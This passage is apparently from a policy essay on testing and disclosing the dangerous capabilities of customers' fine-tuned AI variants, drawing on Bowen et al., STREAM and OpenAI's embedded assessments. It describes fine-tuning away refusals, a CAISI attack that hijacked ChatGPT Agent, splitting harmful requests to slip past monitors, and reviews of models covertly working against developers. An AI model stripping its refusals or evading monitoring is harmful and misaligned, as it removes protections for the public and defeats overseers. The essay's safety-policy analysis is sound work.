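The scores are now out of date, because the developers of the tested models have since released much stronger ones. The scores were also rough at the time. A compliance rate of 10–15% on 39 requests is only about four to six answers, and Bowen and colleagues warned against treating the numbers as definitive.

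Their way of combining the two measurements has held up better. Each combination leads to a different release decision, shown in the middle column below. They were writing about developers' own models, so the right-hand column extends their scheme to a variant that a provider has fine-tuned as a test.

| Result | Release decision, according to Bowen and colleagues | If a fine-tuned variant gives this result |
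|---|---|---|
| **Low capability, reliable refusals** | Hosted access and open weights are both likely to be safe. | The provider can offer this kind of fine-tuning. |
| **Low capability, weak refusals** | Release may be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before it releases stronger models. | The provider can offer it for now, but shouldn't count on refusals when it opens a stronger model to fine-tuning. |
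| **High capability, reliable refusals** | Hosted access may be safe with restrictions. The developer should keep the weights private and allow fine-tuning only with highly reliable safeguards. | The refusals survived this training but might not survive a customer's. The provider should restrict access and monitor use. |
| **High capability, weak refusals** | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release. | The provider should withhold fine-tuning until safeguards outside the model can contain the risk. |

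A model's row depends on which score counts as "high" capability. If the highest acceptable chemistry score is 60%, GPT-4o belongs in the bottom row and o1 in the one above it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro belong in the top row, and Bowen and colleagues thought these two might have been safe even with open weights. If the limit is 80%, all four models have acceptable capability and GPT-4o's only problem is its weak refusals. If a provider published scores without its limit, readers could not tell which decision the scores supported.

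The scheme is most useful when a variant falls in a different row from its base model. Suppose the limit is 60%, and a base model scores 52% and refuses reliably, so the provider could publish the weights. The provider then fine-tunes the model on technical chemistry, and the variant scores 61% and complies with half the dangerous requests. That puts the variant in the bottom row, and the results no longer support publishing the weights. If the variant had scored 52% and complied just as often, the provider would have learned that the model's refusals were fragile but that this training hadn't increased its dangerous capabilities.

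An experiment in the same paper had the second outcome. Bowen and colleagues examined versions of Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models, that had been fine-tuned to be helpful-only. These versions refused far less often but kept roughly the same scores on the multiple-choice chemistry test. Training that only targets refusals is unlikely to teach chemistry, so the result is weak evidence about what a customer could achieve by fine-tuning on a large technical dataset.

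Google's tests of Gemini 1.5 show why a single measurement can mislead. According to Bowen and colleagues, Google tested for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards in place, while its cloud service let customers fine-tune the model without restrictions on the training data. Any customer could therefore try to train away the model's refusals, and Google's results did not cover the model without them.

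The proposal requires a company to create a model without safeguards, which somebody might steal. Bowen and colleagues think strict security and restricted access can manage this risk. Theft would be more dangerous if the company had deliberately trained the model to be good at chemistry or hacking, so the case for publishing tests of such models also depends on whether the company can guard or delete them.

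Bowen and colleagues ask for less public disclosure than their paper's title might suggest. They want companies to state publicly, at a minimum, whether a model crossed each capability threshold. If publishing more detail would be a security risk, companies would give the methods and results to a government institute, which would write a public summary. Publishing even the minimum would be new for fine-tuned variants. A provider could say, for example, that none of the five variants it trained had crossed its biological threshold, but readers couldn't tell whether the provider had tried hard to make them cross it.

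### What a useful publication would contain

McCaslin and colleagues proposed the STREAM standard in August 2025 to make such claims possible to check. Its 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests fall into six groups, ranging from the threat a test addresses to how the developer interprets the result. The drafters consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers tests based on question sets and leaves out trials with human participants, but McCaslin and colleagues think extending the standard to fields such as cybersecurity would be fairly simple.

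STREAM isn't specifically about customers' variants, but several of its criteria fit them well. A provider that followed it might publish something like this, with every entry invented:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| **Variant tested** | The released version of Model A, with further training to stop refusals and then on technical chemistry. No filters or monitoring during the test. |
| **Training effort** | Four specialists worked for six weeks. An annex describes the dataset and the training method. |
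| **Scores** | The low-refusal base model scored 52% (95% confidence interval 45–59%). The variant scored 61% (54–68%). One run each on 200 questions. |
| **Comparisons** | Chemists with doctorates scored 58%. The best open-weight model scored 63%. |
| **Limits** | Written questions only, with no laboratory work. No variant trained on confidential industrial data. |

The first entry matters because "Model A" could refer to several models. STREAM asks developers to say whether they tested the version they deployed and, if not, to estimate how far its capabilities differ. It also asks which safeguards were active. Testing only a low-refusal version can mislead too, because training a model not to refuse may damage its abilities. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two chemical and biological tests of o1, OpenAI's version with safeguards outperformed the one without.

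A low score is more reassuring when more effort went into the fine-tuning. If four specialists spend six weeks trying to make a model dangerous and fail, that is fairly reassuring, but a failed attempt that lasted an afternoon is not. McCaslin and colleagues cite Adler's observation that readers learn much less from the words "custom fine-tuning" than from the kind of data and methods involved, and a report must describe the dataset to get full marks under STREAM. Developers can leave out hazardous details if they show them to an independent body and include its statement in the report.

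Providers should publish the scores with their margins of error. In the example, the variant gained nine points and passed the 60% limit on a test of 200 questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the true gain could be anything from about zero to almost 19 points, so the result is not a clear warning. The provider could narrow that range by comparing the models' answers question by question, or by using a longer test. STREAM also treats the highest score across runs as informative, because a model with an unremarkable average may occasionally give a very dangerous answer.

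The same score can mean different things depending on what it is compared with. If a free open-weight model already scores 63%, a variant at 61% adds little risk, at least on this test. Without that figure, readers might take the variant for a new danger. A missing comparison can also lead readers to underestimate a model's capabilities. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini outscored them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

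The format of a test can also hide an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required selecting every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A provider comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model could miss a gain in the same way, so it should say how it ran the test and whether the test's designers recommend a different method.

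Published reports on base models don't yet meet this standard. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. None met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would prove the developer's conclusions wrong. Fine-tuning for a test is a form of elicitation, so readers of a report on variants would most need a full description of elicitation, the weakest part of existing reports.

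McCaslin and colleagues, who tried writing example answers, report that many of these criteria take only a few sentences to satisfy. For fine-tuned variants, most of the work would be the training and testing, not the write-up. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a provider could get full marks for a thorough description of a weak test on a badly trained variant, although outside experts would then have the information they needed to say that the test was weak.

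## The case that base-model tests and access controls are enough

A provider can agree that outsiders need good reports on its base models and still see no reason to test fine-tuned variants. It has already measured what the base model can do, and every hosted variant runs on its servers. Most of this case appears in OpenAI's safety policy, one of its model cards and its instructions to customers.

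### What a base-model test can rule out

One test of a low-refusal base model covers every variant that is merely more willing to answer, however many customers there are.

The remaining case is a customer who makes the model more skilled, for which the provider needs to know the most that fine-tuning can add. Suppose the low-refusal model scores 40 on an invented scale, the danger threshold is 70, and fine-tuning can add at most 15 points. No variant can then score above 55, so nobody needs to test each one.

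OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* confirms that reinforcement fine-tuning can't teach a model a task it never gets right. A tester could therefore use the base model's results to estimate how many tasks a fine-tuned version could solve. Suppose the base model attempts each of 100 tasks many times. It usually solves 40 of them, occasionally solves another 15, and never solves the remaining 45. The rough upper limit for this kind of training would then be 55 tasks.

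The estimate depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task will succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time. If its chance is 1%, it will do so only about 40% of the time, and the tester will wrongly classify most such tasks as "never" solved. Practice on the easier tasks might also help with the harder ones.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) also provides some experimental support. It reports that the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to be dangerous still scored below o3, a model under the High threshold.

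In supervised fine-tuning, however, the customer supplies the right answers, so the model doesn't have to find them itself. OpenAI suggests collecting a larger model's best answers and training a smaller model on them, so that the smaller one performs about as well on that task. Testing only the small model before this training would understate how capable it could become. The provider could use the larger model's score as the limit instead, but customers can also train on answers from a rival's model or from human experts, and the provider has no score for those.

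The bound from base-model tests fails if fine-tuning adds enough capability. GPT-4.1 is probably far enough below the threshold to leave room for error, but Astra is already above OpenAI's highest cyber threshold. A test can't show that variants stay below a threshold the base model has already crossed, so for the strongest models the provider has to rely on controlling who uses them and how.

### Control over a hosted model

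OpenAI lists three claims a developer could make to show that malicious users won't cause severe harm with a capable model. The first is robustness, meaning that users can't get dangerous help from the model, for instance because it reliably refuses. The second is usage monitoring, which has to stop or catch malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The third is trust-based access, under which the provider admits only people who won't misuse the model.

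Fine-tuning threatens robustness most directly because it changes the model itself, while monitoring and trust-based access work outside the model. A customer who trains away every refusal still has to send requests through the provider's servers, from an account the provider can close.

Monitoring gives a serious reason not to put too much weight on test scores, because it shows what people actually ask a variant to do, while a test shows only how the variant answers questions written in advance. If a chemical supplier's variant suddenly starts receiving questions about nerve agents, its score on last month's test hardly matters. OpenAI has called re-running capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach" to judging its safeguards, and now prefers to assess each safeguard separately. For monitoring, that could mean measuring how much misuse the monitors catch, how often they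 raise false alarms and how quickly staff respond. For access controls, it could mean checking whether banned users can come back under new names.

These are the right things to measure, but the framework contains no results for any of them. A provider that wants the public to accept monitoring instead of tests of variants would have to show that the monitoring works.

Monitoring also works better against some harms than others. A criminal who automates attacks on thousands of companies needs the model again and again, and each request is another chance to catch him. Someone who needs help with one difficult laboratory step may get it in a single afternoon, and closing the account the next day would be too late.

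Privacy makes misuse harder to detect. Some of OpenAI's business customers use Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, the existing safeguards judged each request separately. A customer who split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions would have been difficult to spot. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a limited warning signal, without showing its staff the content. Customers can then investigate the alert in their own records, which is less useful when the customer, rather than one of its users, is responsible for the misuse.

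Access controls don't work once the weights are public. The model's trained refusals remain, but they may offer little protection. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that such refusals barely slowed its testers. The argument for relying on access controls therefore applies only to hosted fine-tuning.

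### The cost of testing every variant

OpenAI reported that by April 2024, thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on the fine-tuning service it had opened in August 2023. Most of these models were presumably for routine tasks. OpenAI recommends supervised fine-tuning for classification, translation, fixed output formats and correcting failures to follow instructions, and its examples of reinforcement fine-tuning include assigning medical billing codes and reviewing legal documents. Few people would learn much from the bioweapons scores of models trained for such tasks.

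AISI tests whether models can break into simulated company networks step by step. One attempt at the full length AISI allows cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and AISI made ten attempts per model on its main network. At that rate, testing 200,000 variants on this network alone would cost $170 million, excluding staff and biology tests.

False alarms would make testing more expensive. If two of those 200,000 variants were dangerous and the test wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, the provider would have to investigate about 2,000 variants to find the two dangerous ones.

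But the same attempt cost AISI an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, which would reduce the bill for 200,000 variants to about $2.4 million. Even at $85, an attempt costs less than an hour of reinforcement fine-tuning, for which OpenAI charged $100, according to TensorZero's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*

Cost is a convincing reason not to run a full evaluation of every fine-tuned variant, but a weak reason to run none, because cheaper arrangements are possible. OpenAI's framework divides tests into "scalable evaluations", which are automated, and "deep dives", which can include expert testing and laboratory studies. Every covered model gets the automated tests, and only some get a deep dive. A host could do the same with variants, or limit even the automated tests to customers whose training data involves biology, chemistry or hacking.

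### If a similar model is free to download

The providers' remaining argument concerns marginal risk. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models generally. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company ran its biology tests on other open models, and that on most of the tests at least one of those models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b.

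The same reasoning applies to hosted fine-tuning. If an attacker can download an equally good model and fine-tune it himself, a provider that refuses him service prevents very little and may lose the chance to monitor him.

For the models OpenAI has offered for fine-tuning, the argument is strong. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These figures come from its comparison of May 2026:

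| Model | How customers can fine-tune it | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | On OpenAI's servers | 137.6 | 135.1–142.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open weights | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 |
| o4-mini | On OpenAI's servers | 146.9 | 143.7–153.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open weights | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not on OpenAI's fine-tuning list | 158.2 | 155.4–165.8 |

Anyone refused access to GPT-4.1 could download Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and start with a clearly better model. The comparison with o4-mini is less certain because the ranges overlap. The index measures general ability, so it can't show that Kimi K2.6 and GPT-4.1 are equally useful for making a weapon, but it would be surprising if GPT-4.1 were unusually good at that.

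The table also shows where the argument stops working. GPT-5.5 is well ahead of Kimi K2.6, and a provider that opened GPT-5.5 to fine-tuning couldn't point to an equivalent free model. How long that would remain true depends on the lag between closed and open models, and estimates differ:

- Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025.
- In May 2026 it found an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, which is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.
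- AISI's July 2026 estimate for cyber tasks was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

The last two estimates come from different tests of different open models, GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3, both from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's lower figure comes from short tasks that each test a particular skill. The higher figure comes from the simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack. AISI considers the network evidence weaker because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI also put little effort into getting the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

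For general ability, the error may run in the other direction. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it describes its data as imperfect. If that conclusion is right and the same correction applies to Epoch AI's figure of four months, the real lag is closer to eight.

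Measuring the lag in months can be misleading, because a six-month lag can mean a larger gap in capability just after a jump than during steady progress. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. That summer, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's newer model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it "significantly below" the newest cyber-capable models, even though, as The Decoder reported, it had set a new high for open-weight models.

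AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Network defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Letting customers fine-tune the newest closed models would shorten that time if the controls failed.

The value of refusing fine-tuning depends on how much damage each attack would do, as well as how many attacks the refusal prevents. Suppose that when a provider refuses, 99 of every 100 attackers switch to an open model and do just as much damage, while one gives up. If each attack would do $1 million in damage, the refusal prevents an average of $10,000 in damage per attacker, which may not justify turning away thousands of honest customers. If each attack would do $10 billion in damage, the average is $100 million, even though the refusal still stops only one attacker in a hundred.

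In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A provider could cite this as proof that a dangerous tool is already freely available, but it is also evidence that a somewhat better tool could do a lot of harm.

OpenAI accepts only a limited version of the argument that others already offer the same capability. Its High threshold for biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 doesn't make OpenAI's model count as less capable. If a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it concludes that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly announce the change and remain more protective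 than the rival.

### What customers gain, and what stricter checks cost them

OpenAI gives practical reasons to fine-tune. A fine-tuned model needs shorter prompts, which saves money and can make replies faster. A firm can train on confidential material without including it in every request. It can also train a small model to do one job well when a larger one would cost too much. The chemical supplier would benefit in all these ways if it answered thousands of emails a month.

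When OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, VentureBeat listed results from early users:

| Company | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Ambience Healthcare | Assigning medical codes | 12 points above physicians |
| Harvey | Finding citations in legal documents | 20% better, matching GPT-4o's accuracy at higher speed |
| Runloop | Writing code for the payment company Stripe's software | 12% better |
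| Milo | Complicated scheduling | 25 points more correct |
| SafetyKit | Content moderation | Accuracy score up from 86% to 90% |

These success stories come from a product launch, so they show what fine-tuning can achieve rather than what a typical customer gets. TensorZero, which sells tools for building AI applications, ran its own comparison on data extraction, programming and customer service. It found that reinforcement fine-tuning had mixed results and cost 100 to 700 times as much as supervised fine-tuning. Still, some of the benefits are substantial, and SafetyKit's is a safety benefit, since a provider that barred every customer working with harmful text would also exclude moderators.

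Stricter checks would affect legitimate customers as well as attackers, though the evidence about how often checks block legitimate work is anecdotal. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The user said the same file had worked with GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged nothing in it, even at a very sensitive setting. Another user objected to spending time and money on a dataset only to have OpenAI block it a month later.

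Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the file was harmless. But if the user copied the error message correctly, the complaint shows that OpenAI screens at least some training files, although its fine-tuning guide doesn't mention this. The reason given in the quoted message was "too many examples" that broke the rules, with no indication of which ones. That isn't enough information for an honest customer to fix a file, and a dishonest customer can still keep changing one until it passes.

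A screen for dangerous chemistry would make this worse for our supplier. Its emails are full of references to acids, solvents and how to handle them, and a filter strict enough to catch a careful poisoner might well reject them. The supplier could appeal to a human reviewer if the provider employed enough reviewers. But stricter data screening would still cause much more disruption than testing the finished variant and letting the customer use it unless the result was alarming.

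### Keeping fine-tuning away from the strongest models

The cautious form of the providers' position is to offer fine-tuning only on models far below the danger threshold. OpenAI's list of models available for fine-tuning fits this description, and the company has limited reinforcement fine-tuning to o4-mini. This avoids most of the problems above, because the bound has plenty of room for error, open models of similar quality already exist, and a monitoring failure would matter less.

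That caution hurts customers, though perhaps less than the success stories suggest. Many could get more from a newer model with a good prompt than from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which is about 20 points behind GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. The loss is greater for a hospital or law firm with thousands of examples of its own conventions, too many to fit in a prompt. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another anecdotal forum thread, one developer worried that the money already spent on a GPT-4.1 variant would be wasted, and another complained that the remaining products left no room for experiment.

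Some of these customers will move to open-weight models. AISI lists good reasons to do so: they can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model as they like and rely on it without fear that a provider will change or retire it. But if most of the demand for fine-tuning strong models moves there too, the provider will have protected its own model but will no longer be able to see what people are training.

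Withholding access also works only for a limited time. If open models remain four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, an attacker who can't fine-tune a new closed model in January may be able to fine-tune an open one of similar ability by August. The delay helps if software companies use it to fix their products. A provider that tested fine-tuned versions of its new model during that time could warn those companies what attackers may soon be able to do. It couldn't do this from base-model scores alone if fine-tuning adds much capability.

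## The case for showing results only to outside reviewers

A provider can warn software companies about what a fine-tuned model can do without telling everyone else. Supporters of confidential disclosure would take the same approach to dangerous-capability results in general. The provider would show the results to a few outside reviewers, such as government institutes and nonprofit evaluators, and the public would get a summary.

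The main worry is that a full report would inform attackers as well as people who want to judge safety. True information that could help somebody cause harm is usually called an information hazard. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that test transcripts might reveal facts about specific pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Records of a fine-tuning test might also contain the training data and ways around those safeguards.

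### What each kind of release gives away

How serious the worry is depends on what the provider releases:

| Release | What a reader learns about safety | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** | Whether any variant crossed the provider's threshold, with no means of checking | Almost nothing, unless the answer is yes, which marks the model as worth fine-tuning or stealing |
| **Score** | How close a variant came to the threshold and how much the fine-tuning added | A hint about which company's model to choose |
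| **Test questions** | Whether the test measured anything relevant to a real attack | Clues about which steps experts consider hardest |
| **Training method** | Whether the provider tried hard enough for a low score to mean much | A recipe |
| **Weights** | Anything a skilled tester cares to find out | The dangerous model itself |

A provider has no good reason to publish the weights of a model it trained to be dangerous. Publishing the model's scores is much safer. A criminal might prefer the model with the highest published score, but criminals can already consult general rankings such as Epoch AI's or try several models themselves.

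Publishing test questions is riskier and can also spoil the test. Casper and colleagues note in their 2024 audit paper that developers who know about a test can change how a model responds to it without fixing the underlying flaws.

The training method is the hard case. Suppose ten recipes look promising, each takes three weeks to try, and only one works (the numbers are invented). An attacker who tries them in random order will need about 16 weeks on average. If the provider's report names the recipe that works, or lists the nine that fail, he will need only three weeks.

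Yet readers need to know the method before they can interpret a low score. A reviewer who has promised confidentiality can read the method and tell the public whether the attempt was serious. I find this a convincing argument for keeping the method private, but it doesn't justify hiding the score.

### Why a provider might also withhold the score

One possible reason is that the provider needs time to fix a problem. In July 2025, CAISI, a US government institute, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that at first looked useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent had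 access to and impersonate the user on other websites.

OpenAI described the attack publicly in September. If CAISI had published its findings immediately, criminals could have used them before OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities. OpenAI now wants this kind of delay as a general rule. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's seven principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication.

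The need for time justifies delaying publication by weeks or months, and a delay works best for hosted models. If a reviewer finds that customers can fine-tune a hosted model past a threshold, the provider can close the service and then publish. Nobody can recall open weights, so the fine-tuning recipe for an open-weight model may have to stay private for years. The provider can still publish the score, perhaps after software companies have been warned.

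Companies may also test more candidly if only outside reviewers see the results. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks companies run when they give evaluators deeper access. Many of these assessments are voluntary, so a company that expects every bad score to make the news may test less, or train its test variants less aggressively. Private testing is better than none if those are the only options, but the argument is weaker where the law requires the tests, and withholding results from the public is hard to reconcile with a company's promise to be open.

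Government institutes can also draw on national security expertise that journalists and rival companies lack, which helps them judge weapons-related results. OpenAI cites this expertise as a reason for its voluntary agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI. Work under those agreements has included joint testing of safeguards against biological misuse.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how private results can lead to a public document. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, it wrote the public report. The exercise assessed companies rather than individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically.

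Periodic outside review could suit fine-tuning. Reviewers can't test every customer's variant, but once or twice a year they could examine a provider's whole fine-tuning service, including which base models it offers, how the provider's own dangerous variants scored and how often its monitors caught misuse.

### What reviewers need to see

A reviewer who can only ask a model questions has little basis to vouch for it. Charnock and colleagues divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have to evaluate it.

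They distinguish three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives a full view of the internals and also lets evaluators change the training objective.

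The paper combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Black-box, including versions without refusals | Grey-box, including fine-tuning on the evaluators' data | White-box, including fine-tuning with a custom objective |
| **Information about the company's own tests** | Brief statements, for example on whether any results conflict | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
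| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **When it might suit** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, when the release decision depends on the results |

The difference between AL1 and AL2 is the important one for this dispute. Evaluators at AL1 can test a low-refusal version of the base model, but they need AL2 to train their own variants and find out whether fine-tuning adds any capabilities. With AL2, they also wouldn't have to trust that the provider had made a serious attempt at fine-tuning, because they could make one themselves.

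Charnock and colleagues say fine-tuning access is especially valuable for models that users can modify, such as GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. They also cite the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside testing and recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can. That seems a sensible minimum, since otherwise customers could modify the model in ways that its safety reviewers couldn't.

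Their main recommendation is AL2, which they say companies can provide now. They consider it unlikely to pose significant security risks, and describe precautions that other industries already use. Evaluators can work through the company's servers, so the weights stay there. Companies can also log what evaluators do, limit each person to the files the job requires, and have everyone sign confidentiality agreements.

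In practice, access has often fallen short even of AL1. The 20 business days come from the European Union's code of practice, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. A team that first has to train its own variants would need even longer. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information about current access, so some companies may privately offer more. The three levels also cover only what evaluators see and don't settle what they may publish.

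### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI has since tried a closer arrangement, in which reviewers work inside the company. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

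| Assessor | What it will examine | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A second review, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks from early December, with a longer review planned for early 2027 |
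| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Not specified |

Apollo will write two public reports. According to Apollo's terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

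Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version. Transluce has promised to list the access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its findings. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

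OpenAI's announcement includes protocols on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which in other industries usually restrict a reviewer's next job. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and can reject members of Transluce's team over conflicts of interest. A ban on payment doesn't remove every conflict. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

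None of the published scopes includes customers' fine-tuned variants. OpenAI described the first assessments as covering "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Reviewers will see models partway through OpenAI's own training, which should help them somewhat to understand how training changes behavior. But they will be checking whether a model deceives its developers, and a variant that doesn't could still help someone carry out a poisoning.

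The scope follows from the reviewers' concerns. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version come too late to catch dangers that arise during development. Those tests also come too early to cover the variants that customers fine-tune afterward. OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning will close while Transluce is still working, so a later phase has little reason to add customers' variants.

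Anthropic pledged embedded evaluators with employee-level access before Altman did. Charnock and colleagues report that, for earlier models, Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters worked. The public evidence on Google DeepMind is thinner. Google has used outside evaluations before release and has let outsiders adjust how its models choose words, but neither is comparable to a team working inside the company. None of these known arrangements specifically covers the dangerous capabilities of customers' variants.

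### Whether the public can rely on the reviewers

Reviewers can only report on what the company lets them see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI approves team members in many cases and can choose which staff they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

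OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce describes its access as broader than outside evaluators have generally had, but not comparable to the "employee-like" access Altman promised.

Reviewers who hope to be invited back may also go easy on a company, even if nobody asks them to. Publishing the requests a company refuses is a partial remedy, because refusals can then hurt its reputation. If OpenAI stopped a reviewer from fine-tuning a model that customers could fine-tune, for instance, readers would wonder why. Transluce can also take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee, but that committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a legislator may not consider it independent.

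A summary can also leave out the worst results. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose that it had done so, so readers couldn't tell whether the summary was complete.

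The November terms are better because Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their work. But Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a provider applied that clause to fine-tuning tests, it could keep almost everything secret, even the verdict, because a variant trained to be as dangerous as possible is never released and would count as internal-only. An agreement that covered such variants would need to explicitly exempt them from the clause.

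Even complete access can end in an unclear result. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers warned that limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive review is useful if the reviewers explain what stopped them. The danger is that a company will advertise the review without disclosing the result.

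Finally, customers and legislators can't check a confidential result themselves, and they can't rely on reviewers to check a company's promises unless someone gives the reviewers that job. An embedded reviewer could have told Adler in an afternoon whether OpenAI was testing fine-tuned versions as promised, but thezvi observed that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

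Fixed publication rights would help with most of these problems. Before the work starts, the provider and the reviewers would agree on a minimum public statement that the provider can't veto. Here is what one might contain, with every detail invented:

- Two evaluators spent eight weeks fine-tuning Model A and tested six variants. None crossed the provider's biology threshold, and one crossed its cyber threshold.
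- The provider granted eight of nine requests for access. It refused to show the records of its own earlier fine-tuning tests.
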